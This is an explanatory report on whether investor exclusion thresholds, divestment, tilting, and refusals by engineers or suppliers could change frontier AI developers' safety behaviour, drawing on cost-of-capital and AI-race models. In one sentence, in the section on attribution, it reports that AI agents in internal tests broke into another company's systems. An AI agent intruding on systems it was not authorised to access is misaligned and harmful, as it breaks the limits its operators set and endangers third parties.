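# Can exclusion thresholds and refusals to collaborate change the safety behavior of AI developers?

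## What exclusion is and how it could reach an AI developer

Exclusion means refusing to deal with a company because of what it makes or how it behaves. The word comes from investing, where it means declining to own a company's shares or bonds, but suppliers, scientists, employees and customers can exclude a company too. According to *Divesting* (Danthine and Hugard, 2021), a review of research on exclusion, religious organizations started most of the early divestment movements in the nineteenth century. They mostly avoided alcohol, tobacco, gambling and weapons. Later campaigns took up the Vietnam War, apartheid and, from the early 2010s, fossil fuels.

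AI developers are a recent target of exclusion. The companies at issue are frontier developers, which train AI models at or near the limit of current capability. The best known are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Their safety behavior is what they do to prevent serious harm, such as testing models, delaying or restricting them, securing them against theft and disclosing what goes wrong. Outsiders have little formal say in these decisions. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, a paper on control over the pace of AI development, conclude that at most laboratories an outsider can ask, warn or publish but has no power to stop anything.

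A fund chooses where it invests and a chip maker chooses whom it sells to, so either can refuse to deal with an AI developer without the developer's consent. It is much less certain that a refusal will change how the developer behaves.

### Forms of refusal

An exclusion screen is an investor's rule against holding companies that meet stated criteria, such as a church pension fund's rule against owning cigarette makers. The PRI (Principles for Responsible Investment, an international investor network) and two other industry bodies have published common definitions, under which a screen applies to each holding separately rather than to the portfolio average. The church fund therefore cannot offset a cigarette maker by also buying a hospital chain.

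An exclusion threshold is the measured level at which a screen rules a company out. One of the PRI's examples is 10% or more of revenue from making or selling tobacco. An investor using that threshold would keep a supermarket that gets 3% of its revenue from cigarettes but exclude a chain of kiosks that gets 40%. Other thresholds compare a company with its industry's average, which is a weak standard when the whole industry behaves badly, because some companies will always pass.

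Divestment means selling a holding because of the company's conduct or products, as when a university sells its coal shares after a student campaign. Engagement means keeping the holding and using votes, meetings and proposals to press for change. For example, a teachers' pension fund might keep its shares in a clothing retailer, meet the directors and file a proposal for independent factory inspections. Refusing to collaborate means declining to supply, work for, do research with or buy from a company because of its conduct, as when a caterer stops delivering to a warehouse after learning that the manager locks the fire exits.

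A milder option is tilting, where investors hold less of a harmful industry but keep its better-behaved companies. Danthine and Hugard expect favoring the better companies to influence managers more than shunning the whole industry does, because well-designed bonuses depend on how a company's shares perform against others in the same industry. If investors mark down every company together, no manager's relative position changes.

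### Screens on products and screens on conduct

Norway's Government Pension Fund Global, known as the Oil Fund, used both kinds of screen until November 2025. Under the Norwegian government's *Guidelines for Observation and Exclusion of companies*, the fund could not own producers of tobacco or nuclear weapons at all. Under the thresholds for thermal coal, a mining company or power producer could be excluded if it drew 30% or more of its income from coal, based 30% or more of its operations on coal, extracted more than 20 million tonnes a year, or could generate more than 10,000 megawatts from coal. Separate conduct criteria covered companies that posed an unacceptable risk of contributing to harms such as serious or systematic human rights violations, severe environmental damage or gross corruption.

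Excluding a company for its products is easier than excluding it for its conduct. Anyone with the right accounts can work out a company's coal income, and *The Council's activities, 2015–2025*, the Council on Ethics' review of a decade of advising the fund, describes product exclusions as nearly automatic. In conduct cases, the Council had to find reliable information, sometimes in places where investigators could not work safely, and then judge whether the company was closely enough connected to the abuse.

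The requirements for returning also depend on why the fund excluded a company. A tobacco company must give up tobacco, while a company dropped over forced labor can keep its business and change how it runs it. A coal company can return by reducing coal's share of its income, whether by closing mines, selling them, or buying an unrelated business. The limits on tonnes and megawatts that Norway added in 2019 block only the purchase of an unrelated business.

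A frontier developer could face either kind of screen. A rule such as "no companies that train frontier models" is simple to apply, but it treats the most careful developer the same as the least careful. Extending it to suppliers would also exclude a large part of the stock market. Caldecott (2026), in *What do investors believe about AI?*, puts seven companies, including Alphabet, Microsoft and Nvidia, at about a fifth of the MSCI World index, a standard basket of shares from developed countries. A conduct screen could tell developers apart, but the investor would first have to find out how each one behaves, which company accounts don't show.

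The same criteria can also guide engagement. The Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *Interim ethical guidelines for the Government Pension Fund Global* (2026) kept the list of criteria, but the fund now uses it to choose companies for dialogue and voting, and the Council can no longer recommend new exclusions. In October 2026 an expert committee proposed trying engagement first as a general rule and excluding companies only if that fails, according to NHH's *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (2026).

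### Primary and secondary markets

An investor's refusal withholds money from a company only in the primary market, where the company sells new shares or debt and receives the money itself. In the secondary market, investors trade existing shares among themselves. Anthropic's 2026 stock market listing raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic offered new shares alongside existing holders' shares and told buyers that it would receive none of the holders' proceeds. A fund that declined the new shares withheld money from Anthropic only if nobody else bought them. If a fund sells its shares today, the buyer pays the fund, and Anthropic's cash does not change.

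Selling can still affect a company indirectly. Danthine and Hugard describe three ways exclusion can reach it. A large, public sell-off can lower the share price and, with it, the managers' pay. A public announcement can damage the company's standing with staff, customers and politicians. Investors who stay out of the primary market can leave the company short of funds or raise its cost of capital, the return it must offer investors and lenders. Danthine and Hugard think a shortage of funds has the strongest effect, mainly on young, small or local companies, because large established ones pay for projects out of earnings or find other backers.

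Frontier developers fit neither description well. Anthropic is young, but it still has $131 billion of the $141 billion it raised, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentator's close reading of the filing (Mowshowitz, 2026). A company with that much cash can withstand an investor boycott for some time.

Engagement faces a different obstacle at Anthropic, where outside shareholders can make requests but cannot outvote the founders. A company owned by the founders holds 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters, and business partners hold most of the non-voting shares. A separate trust can elect a majority of the board.

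### What a frontier developer needs from others

Money is only one of the things a developer has to get from somebody else.

| Input | Who can withhold it | Who might fill the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Buyers of new shares, lenders | Other investors, banks, the developer's own revenue |
| Chips and data centers | Chip makers, cloud companies, power suppliers | Rival suppliers, data centers the developer builds itself |
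| Skilled staff | Engineers and researchers, current and prospective | Other recruits, AI systems that do research work |
| Outside researchers | Universities, independent evaluators | Other evaluators, in-house teams |
| Customers | Businesses, governments, subscribers | Other customers |

AI companies spend most of their money on computing power from chips and data centers, according to an analysis by Emberson and Edelman of the research group Epoch AI, cited in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026). *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development in the first half of 2026, about four times what it cost to serve its customers. Anthropic has promised to buy at least $475 billion of cloud computing, roughly four-fifths of it from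 Amazon, Alphabet, SpaceXAI and Microsoft.

So a few compute providers, the companies that sell AI chips or rent out the data centers that use them, could badly hurt a developer, but each would have to turn away an enormous order. Alphabet also builds rival models, so its refusal might have little to do with safety. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic also plans its own data centers, which would make it less dependent on cloud companies but not on chip makers.

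Customers can leave fastest. Businesses that pay by use supplied about 80% of Anthropic's $16.28 billion in first-half revenue, and Kahn notes that many contracts let customers cut back or quit with little or no notice. Anthropic is trying to change this with discounts for multi-year deals that customers cannot cancel. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) describes a cycle in which better models attract customers, whose payments finance the next generation of infrastructure. Losing customers would therefore also leave less money for research.

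Staff can raise a company's costs without walking out, by asking for more pay. Danthine and Hugard cite work by Krueger and colleagues in which companies with very good environmental reputations had wage costs about 10% lower.

Outside researchers have the least leverage. Few can afford the computing power to reproduce or check frontier results, so they often depend on the developer for access. They can withhold little besides credibility, such as an independent test result that the developer can show to customers and regulators. Their refusal may also backfire, since it removes people who might have found a dangerous fault.

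### What would count as a change in safety behavior

A developer's announcement after a refusal may be weak evidence that its behavior has changed. A chief executive's statement that safety matters is easy to make and commits nobody. A published policy is somewhat better evidence, because outsiders can later compare it with what the company did. After assessing more than 1,000 cases, the Council on Ethics found that companies do not necessarily carry out the strategies they write, and it began asking for risk assessments, whistleblowing reports and action plans. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a stricter test for AI, which requires a named person who owns the decision, the date the arrangement took effect, a number that somebody else can measure, and a power to stop that someone has used or tested under independent observation.

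A contract term binds a developer more tightly than its own policy does, because the developer can rewrite the policy at any time but needs the other party's agreement to change the contract. A delayed or cancelled release costs the developer sales, and outsiders can see it if the developer had announced a date. It is harder for them to tell the reason, since a model may be late because it is unsafe, because it performs badly, or because the company ran short of chips.

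Safety spending is evidence of sustained effort if someone can identify it in the developer's accounts. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), an analysis of insurance for frontier AI, warns that safety investments are hard to separate from improvements in product quality. For example, stopping a model from deleting a customer's files makes it safer and easier to sell. Spending to reduce dangers that no customer would pay to avoid is better evidence.

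The strongest evidence of a developer's good conduct is a pass on an outside audit, if the auditor does not depend on the developer for pay, saw what it needed to see and was free to fail the developer. A pass alone does not show that the developer changed its behavior. That also requires knowing how the developer would have done on the audit before others refused to collaborate with it.

### Five questions to ask of a refusal

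People who refuse to deal with a company in order to change it are counting on the refusal to hurt the company, the company to change its behavior to end that hurt, and the change to reduce the harm the company causes. This can fail at several points.

1. Does the refusal cost the target anything after replacement? Replacement is the filling of the gap by another investor, supplier, worker or customer. Danthine and Hugard expect a company that share and bond buyers turn away to try private markets, banks or lenders with different preferences. If it gets the same money on the same terms, it has lost nothing.

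2. Does the cost depend on the conduct in question? When a fund avoids every AI developer, one that doubles its safety testing pays the same price as one that abolishes it.

3. Can the target remove the cost by changing? Norway's fund could readmit a company once the grounds for excluding it had gone. The change also has to be cheaper for the company than living with the refusal. Managers can do nothing about shares that investors have already sold, so Danthine and Hugard think the threat of a future exclusion by a strong coalition is more likely to influence them.

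4. Does the harm stop, or move to another owner or rival? A coal company can sell a mine to a buyer nobody is watching. With AI the worry is mostly about competitors. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that a developer that pauses alone could lose its place at the frontier while the world gets no safer.

5. Can the change be attributed to the refusal? Attribution means showing that the refusal caused the later change, and the order of events does not settle it. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access. Days earlier, as Rosenbacke and colleagues recount, the researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic in protest at the race between laboratories. But between May and July AI agents in OpenAI's internal tests had also broken into parts of another company's systems, which alarmed the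 whole industry. From the dates alone nobody can tell whether the resignation, the break-in or a plan already under way produced the commitment.

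## What finance theory predicts when investors refuse to hold a firm

When an investor sells a company's shares, somebody else has to buy them. If many investors refuse to own the company, the rest must hold more of it than they would otherwise choose, which they will do only at a lower price. Economists' estimates of this price drop are mostly small, but they depend heavily on how many investors are willing to buy what the others sell.

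### How selling raises the cost of capital

Most later work starts from the model in *The Effect of Green Investment on Corporate Behavior* (Heinkel, Kraus and Zechner, 2001). In this model, "green" investors refuse to hold polluting companies, and prices adjust until every share has an owner.

Suppose 100 equally rich investors each own 1% of a coal company, and 20 of them decide to sell. The other 80 must now own 1.25% each. Each of them will lose more if coal has a bad year, so each wants a higher expected return. The company's profits haven't changed, so buyers can get a higher return only by paying less for the shares. When the company next issues shares, it will get less money for each one, so its cost of capital has gone up.

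When investors require a higher return, a polluting company may respond in two ways. It may drop some projects. A power station that should earn 8% a year is worth building if investors want 7%, but not if they want 9%. Or it may clean up to win back green investors, if that costs less than paying the higher return. Using numbers they considered realistic, Heinkel and colleagues found that no polluting company would reform unless green investors controlled more than 20% of funds. Evidence at the time put their share at 10% or less.

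An AI developer that pays more for capital may build fewer data centers, but the higher cost alone gives it no reason to test its models more carefully.

### Berk and van Binsbergen's formula

Berk and van Binsbergen (2025), in *The impact of impact investing*, an article in the *Journal of Financial Economics*, reduced the problem to a formula that anyone can work out by hand. They compared two imaginary stock markets. In one, all investors are alike and hold a slice of everything. In the other, some investors refuse to hold the targeted companies. The formula gives the extra return that the targeted companies must offer, relative to other companies, because of the refusal:

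change in cost of capital ≈ market risk premium × (excluders' wealth ÷ others' wealth) × f × (1 − ρ²)

- The market risk premium is the extra return that investors demand for holding shares instead of something safe, such as government bonds.
- Excluders' wealth divided by others' wealth is the extra amount of the targeted companies that each remaining investor has to hold. In the coal example it is 20 ÷ 80, or a quarter.
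- f is the targeted companies' share of the whole market. Holding a quarter more of a tiny industry hardly changes anybody's portfolio.
- ρ (rho) is the correlation between the targeted companies' returns and those of the rest of the market. It is 1 if the two always move together and 0 if they are unrelated. The term 1 − ρ² is the part of the targeted shares' movement that other shares cannot reproduce.

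The correlation makes the effect much smaller. Excluders keep their money in the stock market, using it to buy other shares from the investors who buy the targeted ones. Those investors end up with more coal shares and less of everything else, but if coal shares mostly rise and fall with the market, the investors' overall risk barely changes and they require very little extra return.

For the United States, Berk and van Binsbergen used a market risk premium of 6%. They set the excluders' share of wealth at 2%, the share of mutual fund money in funds with environmental or social goals. The targeted companies were those in a large American stock index but not in its socially responsible version. These companies made up 27% of the market by value, and their correlation with the rest was 0.93.

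0.06 × (0.02 ÷ 0.98) × 0.27 × (1 − 0.93²) ≈ 0.000044

That is the 0.44 basis points they report (the rounded inputs give slightly more). A targeted company raising $1 billion would have to offer investors about $44,000 more a year, which is too little to change any serious decision. They also found no detectable effect in the share-price data they examined.

Berk and van Binsbergen also tried less favorable assumptions. Industry groups that represent impact investors gave the highest estimates of the excluders' share, around 33%, which raised the result to 10.6 basis points. A different definition of the targeted companies, with f at 18% and a correlation of 0.8, gave 0.79 basis points. They conclude that excluders would need more than 80% of the market to have a significant effect. This is consistent with the formula, since with their original inputs the cost of capital rises by a full percentage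 point when excluders hold about 82% of all wealth.

### The same calculation for AI companies

If investors refused to hold AI companies, f could be set at one fifth, roughly the share of the MSCI World index held in seven large technology companies. This is a high estimate because it includes chip makers and cloud companies as well as developers. A screen on frontier developers alone would cover less of the market and cost each of them less.

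The correlation is harder to choose, since nobody has settled which companies belong in the group. A reasonable assumption is 0.8, the lower of the two values that Berk and van Binsbergen used. With a 6% premium, and excluders holding 10% of wealth, the formula gives:

0.06 × (0.10 ÷ 0.90) × 0.20 × (1 − 0.8²) = 0.00048, or 4.8 basis points

The table shows the results in basis points for other shares of wealth and other correlations.

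| Excluders' share of wealth | ρ = 0.6 | ρ = 0.8 | ρ = 0.93 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| 10% | 8.5 | 4.8 | 1.8 |
| 30% | 32.9 | 18.5 | 6.9 |

An extra 4.8 basis points on the $81.3 billion that Anthropic raised in its listing is about $39 million a year. The company spent an average of about $54 million a day on computing and infrastructure for research and development in the first half of 2026, so the yearly penalty would equal less than one day of that spending. If investors holding 30% of wealth refused to own the company, the penalty would be about $150 million a year, or just under three days of that spending.

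These figures are too low because the short formula assumes that the targeted shares are only about as volatile as the market. The full formula multiplies each result by the variance of the targeted shares divided by that of the market. If AI shares were one and a half times as volatile as the market, every figure in the table would be 2.25 times as large, and 4.8 basis points would become 10.8, which is still small. Without this adjustment, excluders would need about 70% of all wealth for the effect to reach a full percentage point.

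### When few investors are willing to buy

Many investors who don't exclude a firm still won't buy its shares when they become a bargain, although Berk and van Binsbergen assume they all will. An index fund, for example, holds each company in proportion to its size and does not buy more because a pension fund has sold. *The Impact of Green Investors on Stock Prices* (Cheng, Jondeau and colleagues, 2025) accounts for this by modeling green investors who sell, passive investors who follow a broad index, and active investors who can buy any stock. Only the active investors absorb the shares that the green investors sell.

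The model has 500 companies. Green investors exclude the five most polluting at the end of the first year, the next five a year later, and so on for ten years. When green investors hold 5% of the market and half of the other investors are active, the cost of capital of the first companies excluded rises by 1 to 2 basis points, close to the earlier estimate. When green investors hold 15% and only a tenth of the others are active, it rises by 18 to 24 basis points, and share prices fall by roughly 3% to 6%. If green investors held 30%, the increase would be 41 to 49 basis points.

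The larger figures come from counting only active investors as buyers. If green investors make up 15% of the market, the other 85% could in principle buy the shares they refuse to hold. If nine tenths of that 85% follows an index, only 8.5% of the market is left to buy them, and each active investor has to absorb ten times as much. The same change would roughly multiply every figure in the AI table by ten, so excluders with 10% of wealth would add 48 basis points instead of 4.8. On Anthropic's $81.3 billion, that is about $390 million a year, or the cost of a week of research computing. The true figure would probably be lower, because Cheng and colleagues' shortcut works best when the excluded companies are a small part of the market, and because some index investors would be tempted to start trading if the shares became cheap enough.

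AI companies have two other features that increase the effect of exclusion in this model. First, they may share risks that the rest of the market doesn't have, such as a sudden drop in demand for AI, which would make a large holding of excluded shares riskier. When Cheng and colleagues gave polluting companies a large common risk from climate policy, the increase in the cost of capital reached 93 to 136 basis points. The second feature is size. When they made one of the five companies in the first group much bigger than the others, its share price fell by 7% to 13%, about two to three times as much as before.

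Whether exclusion costs an AI developer almost nothing or a noticeable amount depends mainly on how many investors would buy its shares because they are cheap. Cheng and colleagues set the share of active investors as low as a tenth because many supposedly active funds stay close to an index or rarely trade. They note that estimates of how share prices respond to buying and selling would support an even lower number. This assumption looks more realistic than Berk and van Binsbergen's, but Cheng and colleagues' upper estimates also depend on the share of green investors being far above 2%.

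### A small penalty can hide a large response

Even where the penalty is small, some companies may have changed because of it. Dangl, Halling and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Social Preferences*, model companies that can pay once to switch from a "brown" technology to a "green" one. Investors' dislike of brown companies varies randomly, and some companies switch when it grows strong enough to make switching worthwhile. The remaining investors then have fewer brown shares to hold, so the price of those shares falls less than it otherwise would. The difference in cost of capital between brown and green companies would therefore be very small, even though companies were switching.

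This is a good reason not to judge exclusion by share prices alone, but it is a weaker objection to the estimate of 0.44 basis points. Berk and van Binsbergen calculated that figure for a fixed set of companies, assuming none switched, so it is the penalty a company faces before it responds. A penalty that small would give a company reason to reform only if reform were extremely cheap.

Dangl and colleagues also explain why companies might wait. Switching is expensive and hard to undo, and investors may care less next year. The paper cites a Reuters report that investors withdrew a net $24 billion from climate funds in the first nine months of 2024. A company that expects the pressure to fade does better to wait, and the less certain it is about future pressure, the longer it waits. An AI developer could reason the same way about a costly safety measure if it expected investors' worries to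 pass after the next good quarter.

The University of Rochester's *When socially responsible investing backfires* (2025) describes how investors who buy companies to clean them up can also delay the cleanup. An owner who expects a responsible buyer to pay well for a dirty company has less reason to clean it up first.

### Companies that need new money

The calculations so far assume that a company can always find money at some price. But a start-up with a good project may be unable to raise all the money it needs. *A theory of socially responsible investment* (Oehmke and Opp, 2025) studies companies in this position that can choose between clean and dirty production. Dirty production is more profitable, so ordinary investors will finance more of it, and a founder who would rather run a clean company may choose dirty production to grow. A responsible investor can change this decision by offering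 extra money for clean production and accepting a lower return. The investor makes a difference only if the company would have behaved differently without them.

Berk and van Binsbergen similarly argue that an investor who funds a project that would lose money makes something happen that otherwise wouldn't, while refusing to fund a profitable project achieves little because others will fund it. For example, an investor could offer a young AI company $500 million for its first large data center, on easier terms than anyone else, if the company agrees to let outsiders test each model before release. This is likely to achieve more than selling shares in the same company after it has grown rich.

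Edmans, Levit and Schneemeier (2024) point out in *Socially Responsible Divestment*, though, that Oehmke and Opp's model assumes ordinary investors don't mind risk and have unlimited money to invest. Refusing to invest cannot have an effect under those assumptions, so the model is not evidence that exclusion fails.

The approach also suits few of today's frontier developers. A company with as much cash as Anthropic does not need to accept a single investor's conditions, although its cloud contracts could force it to raise outside money again if its revenue fell short. In Oehmke and Opp's model, the responsible investor does good by helping the clean company grow. But if a larger and more capable AI developer is more dangerous even when it is careful, funding its growth may be a poor way to improve safety.

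### Selling against voting

*Exit versus Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2022) compares "exit", which means selling the shares or boycotting the product, with "voice", which means keeping the shares and voting on what the company does. In its model, each company can pay a fixed cost to stop doing a fixed amount of harm. Investors care mostly about their own money but also give some weight to the welfare of others.

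Exit works poorly in this model because selfish investors buy what the others sell. If a tenth of investors divest, companies lose value equal to only a tenth of the clean-up cost. The number of companies that clean up is:

clean companies = μN − μ(1 − μ) × d ÷ k

Here N is the number of companies, μ is the fraction of investors who divest, d is the clean-up cost and k measures how far prices must fall before other investors will hold more shares. If N is 100 and d ÷ k is 50, five or six companies clean up when a tenth of investors divest, and about 37 do when half divest. When other investors buy more readily, k is smaller and fewer companies clean up. If k is small enough, a modest divestment campaign leads none of them to clean up.

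Broccardo and colleagues illustrate voice with a decision that the chemical company DuPont made in 1984. It could spend $19 million on incinerating a toxic chemical or let it run into the Ohio River, where it would do an estimated $350 million of damage. DuPont polluted the river. An investor with $500,000 spread across the stock market would have lost about 19 cents if DuPont had paid for the incinerator, and the world would have been $331 million better off. Almost anyone who cares about other people at all would vote for that. The Bronfman family, which owned about 20% of DuPont, would have lost $3.8 million. (There is no evidence that the family took part in the decision.)

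When most shareholders hold diversified portfolios and care even slightly about others, a binding vote produces the best result for society. Divestment requires investors to care much more. If every company faced DuPont's choice, nobody would divest unless some investors gave the welfare of others at least 4% as much weight as their own. But if most shareholders are purely selfish, voting achieves nothing, and divestment works better, though still weakly.

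This argument for voice does not carry over easily to Anthropic, because its outside shareholders cannot outvote the founders. Broccardo and colleagues anticipate that founders who expect shareholders to demand costly reforms may set up unequal voting rights in advance. Their model also assumes that everyone knows how much harm a company does and what it would cost to prevent. DuPont's shareholders could have compared $19 million in prevention costs with $350 million in harm. Shareholders voting on whether a developer should delay a model for three months have no such numbers, and even people who care a great deal about others might vote on opposite sides.

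Exit has some advantages that the model leaves out. Newspapers report each sale by a well-known institution, while a shareholder vote makes the news once or twice. Broccardo and colleagues think divestment campaigns are better at informing people and putting social pressure on them. They also warn that investors who announce a boycott will be tempted to drop it, because once some companies have cleaned up, shares in the dirty ones cost the same and earn more. A large fund that publishes its holdings, as Norway's does, can make a more believable threat than thousands of private investors whose trades nobody can check.

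The model also implies that boycotting a single company has no effect on its price, because the boycotters just swap its shares for those of other companies. This extreme result comes from treating all companies as equally risky, which makes them perfect substitutes. Real companies differ, and Cheng and colleagues' figures for the largest excluded company suggest that dropping a very big one would move its price. Even so, excluding one developer is likely to cost it less than a boycott of the entire industry would, since f is smaller and fewer shares with the same risks need new owners.

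### Why tilting can beat exclusion

A boycott of the entire industry gives no developer a reason to improve. Edmans and colleagues compare this blanket exclusion with tilting, in which an investor buys shares in a harmful company only if it takes corrective action. Their model has one harmful company and one large responsible investor. The company's manager can take a corrective action that reduces the harm but lowers profits. The investor announces in advance whether she will tilt or stay away whatever the manager does.

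If the investor refuses to hold the company's shares no matter what it does, the share price falls and the company raises less money, so it grows less and does less harm. But the manager has no reason to take corrective action, because it would not change the investor's decision. If the investor promises to buy shares after the company takes corrective action, the manager can raise the share price by taking it. However, the company then has more money and will expand, and it is still harmful.

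Suppose a company does 100 units of harm a year. Exclusion makes it 2% smaller, which leaves 98 units. Tilting leads the manager to cut the harm per product by 20% but makes the company 5% larger, which leaves 84 units, so tilting is better. If the manager cuts the harm per product by only 4%, tilting leaves about 101 units and exclusion is better. Edmans and colleagues therefore expect exclusion to suit makers of controversial weapons, who can do little to make their products less harmful, and tilting to suit oil companies, which can develop clean energy.

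Whether AI developers are more like oil companies or weapons makers depends on where the danger comes from. If it comes from carelessness, such as poor testing or weak security, a developer can do a lot to reduce it, and tilting makes sense. If any company building more capable models creates a serious risk, however careful it is, the case for exclusion is stronger.

Tilting works only if the manager believes the investor's promise to buy shares if the company reforms. An investor who cares only about reducing harm would rather not buy them even then, because buying would help the company expand. The manager expects this and doesn't reform. An investor who also wants to make money is more believable, because she can profit from the purchase. In another version of the paper, which assumes that the investor cannot commit to future trades, Edmans and colleagues find that companies reform only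 when the investor's social concern is neither very weak nor very strong.

The investor also has to be able to tell whether the company has improved. If safety ratings are unreliable, a manager may spend money on testing and get no credit for it, so the investor has to offer a larger reward to make the risk worthwhile. Exclusion becomes more attractive as ratings become less reliable. Better disclosure should help, but in the version without commitment it also has a drawback. When the market can see exactly what a company has done, the share price also reflects the cost of the reform, which discourages managers who worry about the price.

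### Which companies a threshold rewards

An exclusion threshold makes investment conditional, because an excluded company can regain its investors by meeting the required standard. Edmans and colleagues describe a model by Landier and Lovo in which a fund refuses to finance any company whose harm exceeds a set limit, and companies may stay under the limit to protect their funding. In that model, excluding companies whatever they do has no effect unless the fund is very large.

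A company will meet a safety threshold if doing so costs less than it gains. Suppose an outside organization scores AI developers from 0 to 100 on safety, and investors with 10% of all wealth refuse to hold any developer below 60. For simplicity, assume that failing costs the 4.8 basis points from the earlier calculation. A developer with $50 billion of shareholders' money would then save $24 million a year by scoring 60 or higher.

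A developer with a score of 57 would spend $10 million a year on testing if that raised its score to 60, but a developer with a score of 20 would not spend the $500 million a year it would need to get there. It would gain nothing from spending $100 million to get from 20 to 40, even if this removed far more danger than the step from 57 to 60. A developer with a score of 75 gets no reward for doing better, and it could cut its testing until its score fell to 60 without losing any investors.

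Investors could try to fix this by tilting gradually, holding a little more of a developer for each point it gains. Every developer would then have some reason to improve, but the same $24 million spread evenly over 100 points is only $240,000 a point. The developer at 57 would get $720,000 for moving to 60, which would cost it $10 million, so it would stay where it was. A single threshold may achieve more when investors have little to offer, provided it sits just above where several developers already are, but a gradual scale would motivate more developers when investors have a lot to offer.

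The penalty also shrinks as more developers meet the threshold. Each one that does reduces f, the share of the market that excluders refuse to hold, so the ordinary investors who own the remaining excluded companies bear less risk. Dangl and colleagues find the same effect late in their model's transition to green technology, when brown shares are scarce and investors want some to diversify. The last companies to change are therefore under the least pressure from investors, and in AI the last one could be the most dangerous.

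Investors can keep up some of the pressure by raising the exclusion threshold on a schedule announced in advance. In Cheng and colleagues' model, if green investors will drop a company in ten years, about 70% of the eventual fall in its share price comes immediately. Companies in that model can't avoid exclusion by improving, but a real developer could. If a developer scored 62 and knew the threshold would rise to 70 in two years, it would have a reason to start improving now, as long as it believed investors would follow through.

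## What models of competition predict when a developer is refused staff or supplies

An AI developer that loses an engineer or a cloud contract will look for a replacement. The refusal harms the developer less if the replacement is a good one. Whether it makes anyone safer depends largely on what the developer's rivals do.

### The replacement argument

Suppose an engineer's work is worth $10 million a year to a developer, and the next-best candidate is 90% as good. If the engineer refuses the job, the developer hires the other candidate and loses $1 million, or 10% of what the engineer would have contributed. If the job also stays empty for three months, the developer loses $2.5 million during the gap and $750,000 over the other nine months, or $3.25 million in all. The general formula is:

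loss = contribution × (1 − fraction of the year with someone in the job × relative quality of the replacement)

A developer can lose something when a candidate refuses to work for it, even if other people are willing to do the job. *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), by the careers advice organization 80,000 Hours, points out that the best candidate is often much better than the next, that some jobs stay empty, and that half of a large harm is still a large harm. People sometimes treat the loss as zero because they think somebody else will do the job anyway, and the article apologizes for the organization's past encouragement of this view.

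Workers who refuse a job are hardest to replace when few people have the skills. *Replaceability arguments are overblown* gives the example of the trading firm Jane Street, which hires everyone who is good enough instead of filling a fixed number of posts. Nobody replaces a person who turns down such a firm. 80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* uses supply and demand to estimate the effect of a refusal. When one worker drops out, pay rises a little, which draws in some new workers and leads employers to hire fewer. If a 1% pay rise makes employers cut 1% of jobs and attracts 1% more workers, each refusal removes half a job. If the same rise attracts only 0.25% more workers, because training takes years, each refusal removes 0.8 of a job.

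The same reasoning applies to supplies. If a cloud company that provides 40% of a developer's computing power refuses to keep supplying it, and other cloud companies can replace nine tenths of that, the developer loses 4% of its computing power. It loses more if only one or two other companies could take on such a large order, or if it needs the chips this month and they can't deliver until next year.

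Even a large loss of computing power may cause only a short delay. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months. Halving the computing power used for research lengthens it only to 22.1 months, because the developer's stock of chips keeps growing and because research speed rises less than proportionally with computing power. By the same formula, a 4% cut adds about a week. These figures depend on assumptions about future AI research that nobody can yet check.

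A refusal can also reduce a developer's safety more than its speed. The engineer who quits over safety may be the one who kept asking for another week of testing. A replacement who is 90% as good at building models could be half as good at noticing dangerous ones.

### Races in which safety costs time

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e ("enmity") measures how much it minds losing.

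If the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader chooses:

safety = lead in capability ÷ e, up to a maximum of 1

To see why, suppose the leader is ahead by Δ. The runner-up can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, so winning is worth about s − Δ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The runner-up therefore has no reason to cut corners as long as s is at most Δ ÷ e.

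With an enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.4, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8, and the chance of disaster is 20%. If refusals by staff reduce the leader's capability by 0.2, it still wins, but its safety level falls to 0.4 and the chance of disaster triples to 60%. If the runner-up loses 0.2 instead, the lead grows to 0.6, and the leader can choose complete safety and still win.

Armstrong's teams all have the same attitude to risk, but real developers may not. Suppose Developer A would finish a powerful model in 20 months with a 10% chance of disaster, Developer B would finish in 22 months with a 40% chance, and only the first model finished matters. A's engineers, alarmed by the 10%, walk out and delay A by three months. B then finishes first, so the chance of disaster rises from 10% to 40%, even though the engineers were right that A was unsafe.

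Suppose instead that the engineers offer to stay if A spends an extra month on testing, which would halve its risk. A would then finish in 21 months, still ahead of B, and the chance of disaster would fall to 5%. A has good reason to accept, because it would lose the race if the engineers left. The offer works only because the extra testing takes less time than A's lead. If the testing took three months, A would lose to B whether or not it accepted.

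Some people doubt that a careful developer's lead is worth protecting. *A frontier AI company should shut down* argues that a company moving at full speed will struggle to make its models safe, and that closing it would be worth the loss of its safety research.

### Whether slowing one developer helps

The example assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster. In Gan's model, three equally dangerous developers each add to a shared risk, so slowing any one of them removes some of the danger. Gan starts from a 75% chance of catastrophe, an input taken from a published scenario, not an estimate. If one developer almost stops its research, the other two cut the share of computing power they devote to research from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. Most of that drop comes from the developer that nearly stopped, since the chance would be about 61% even if the others had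 not slowed at all. A rule that slowed all three would lower it to 6%.

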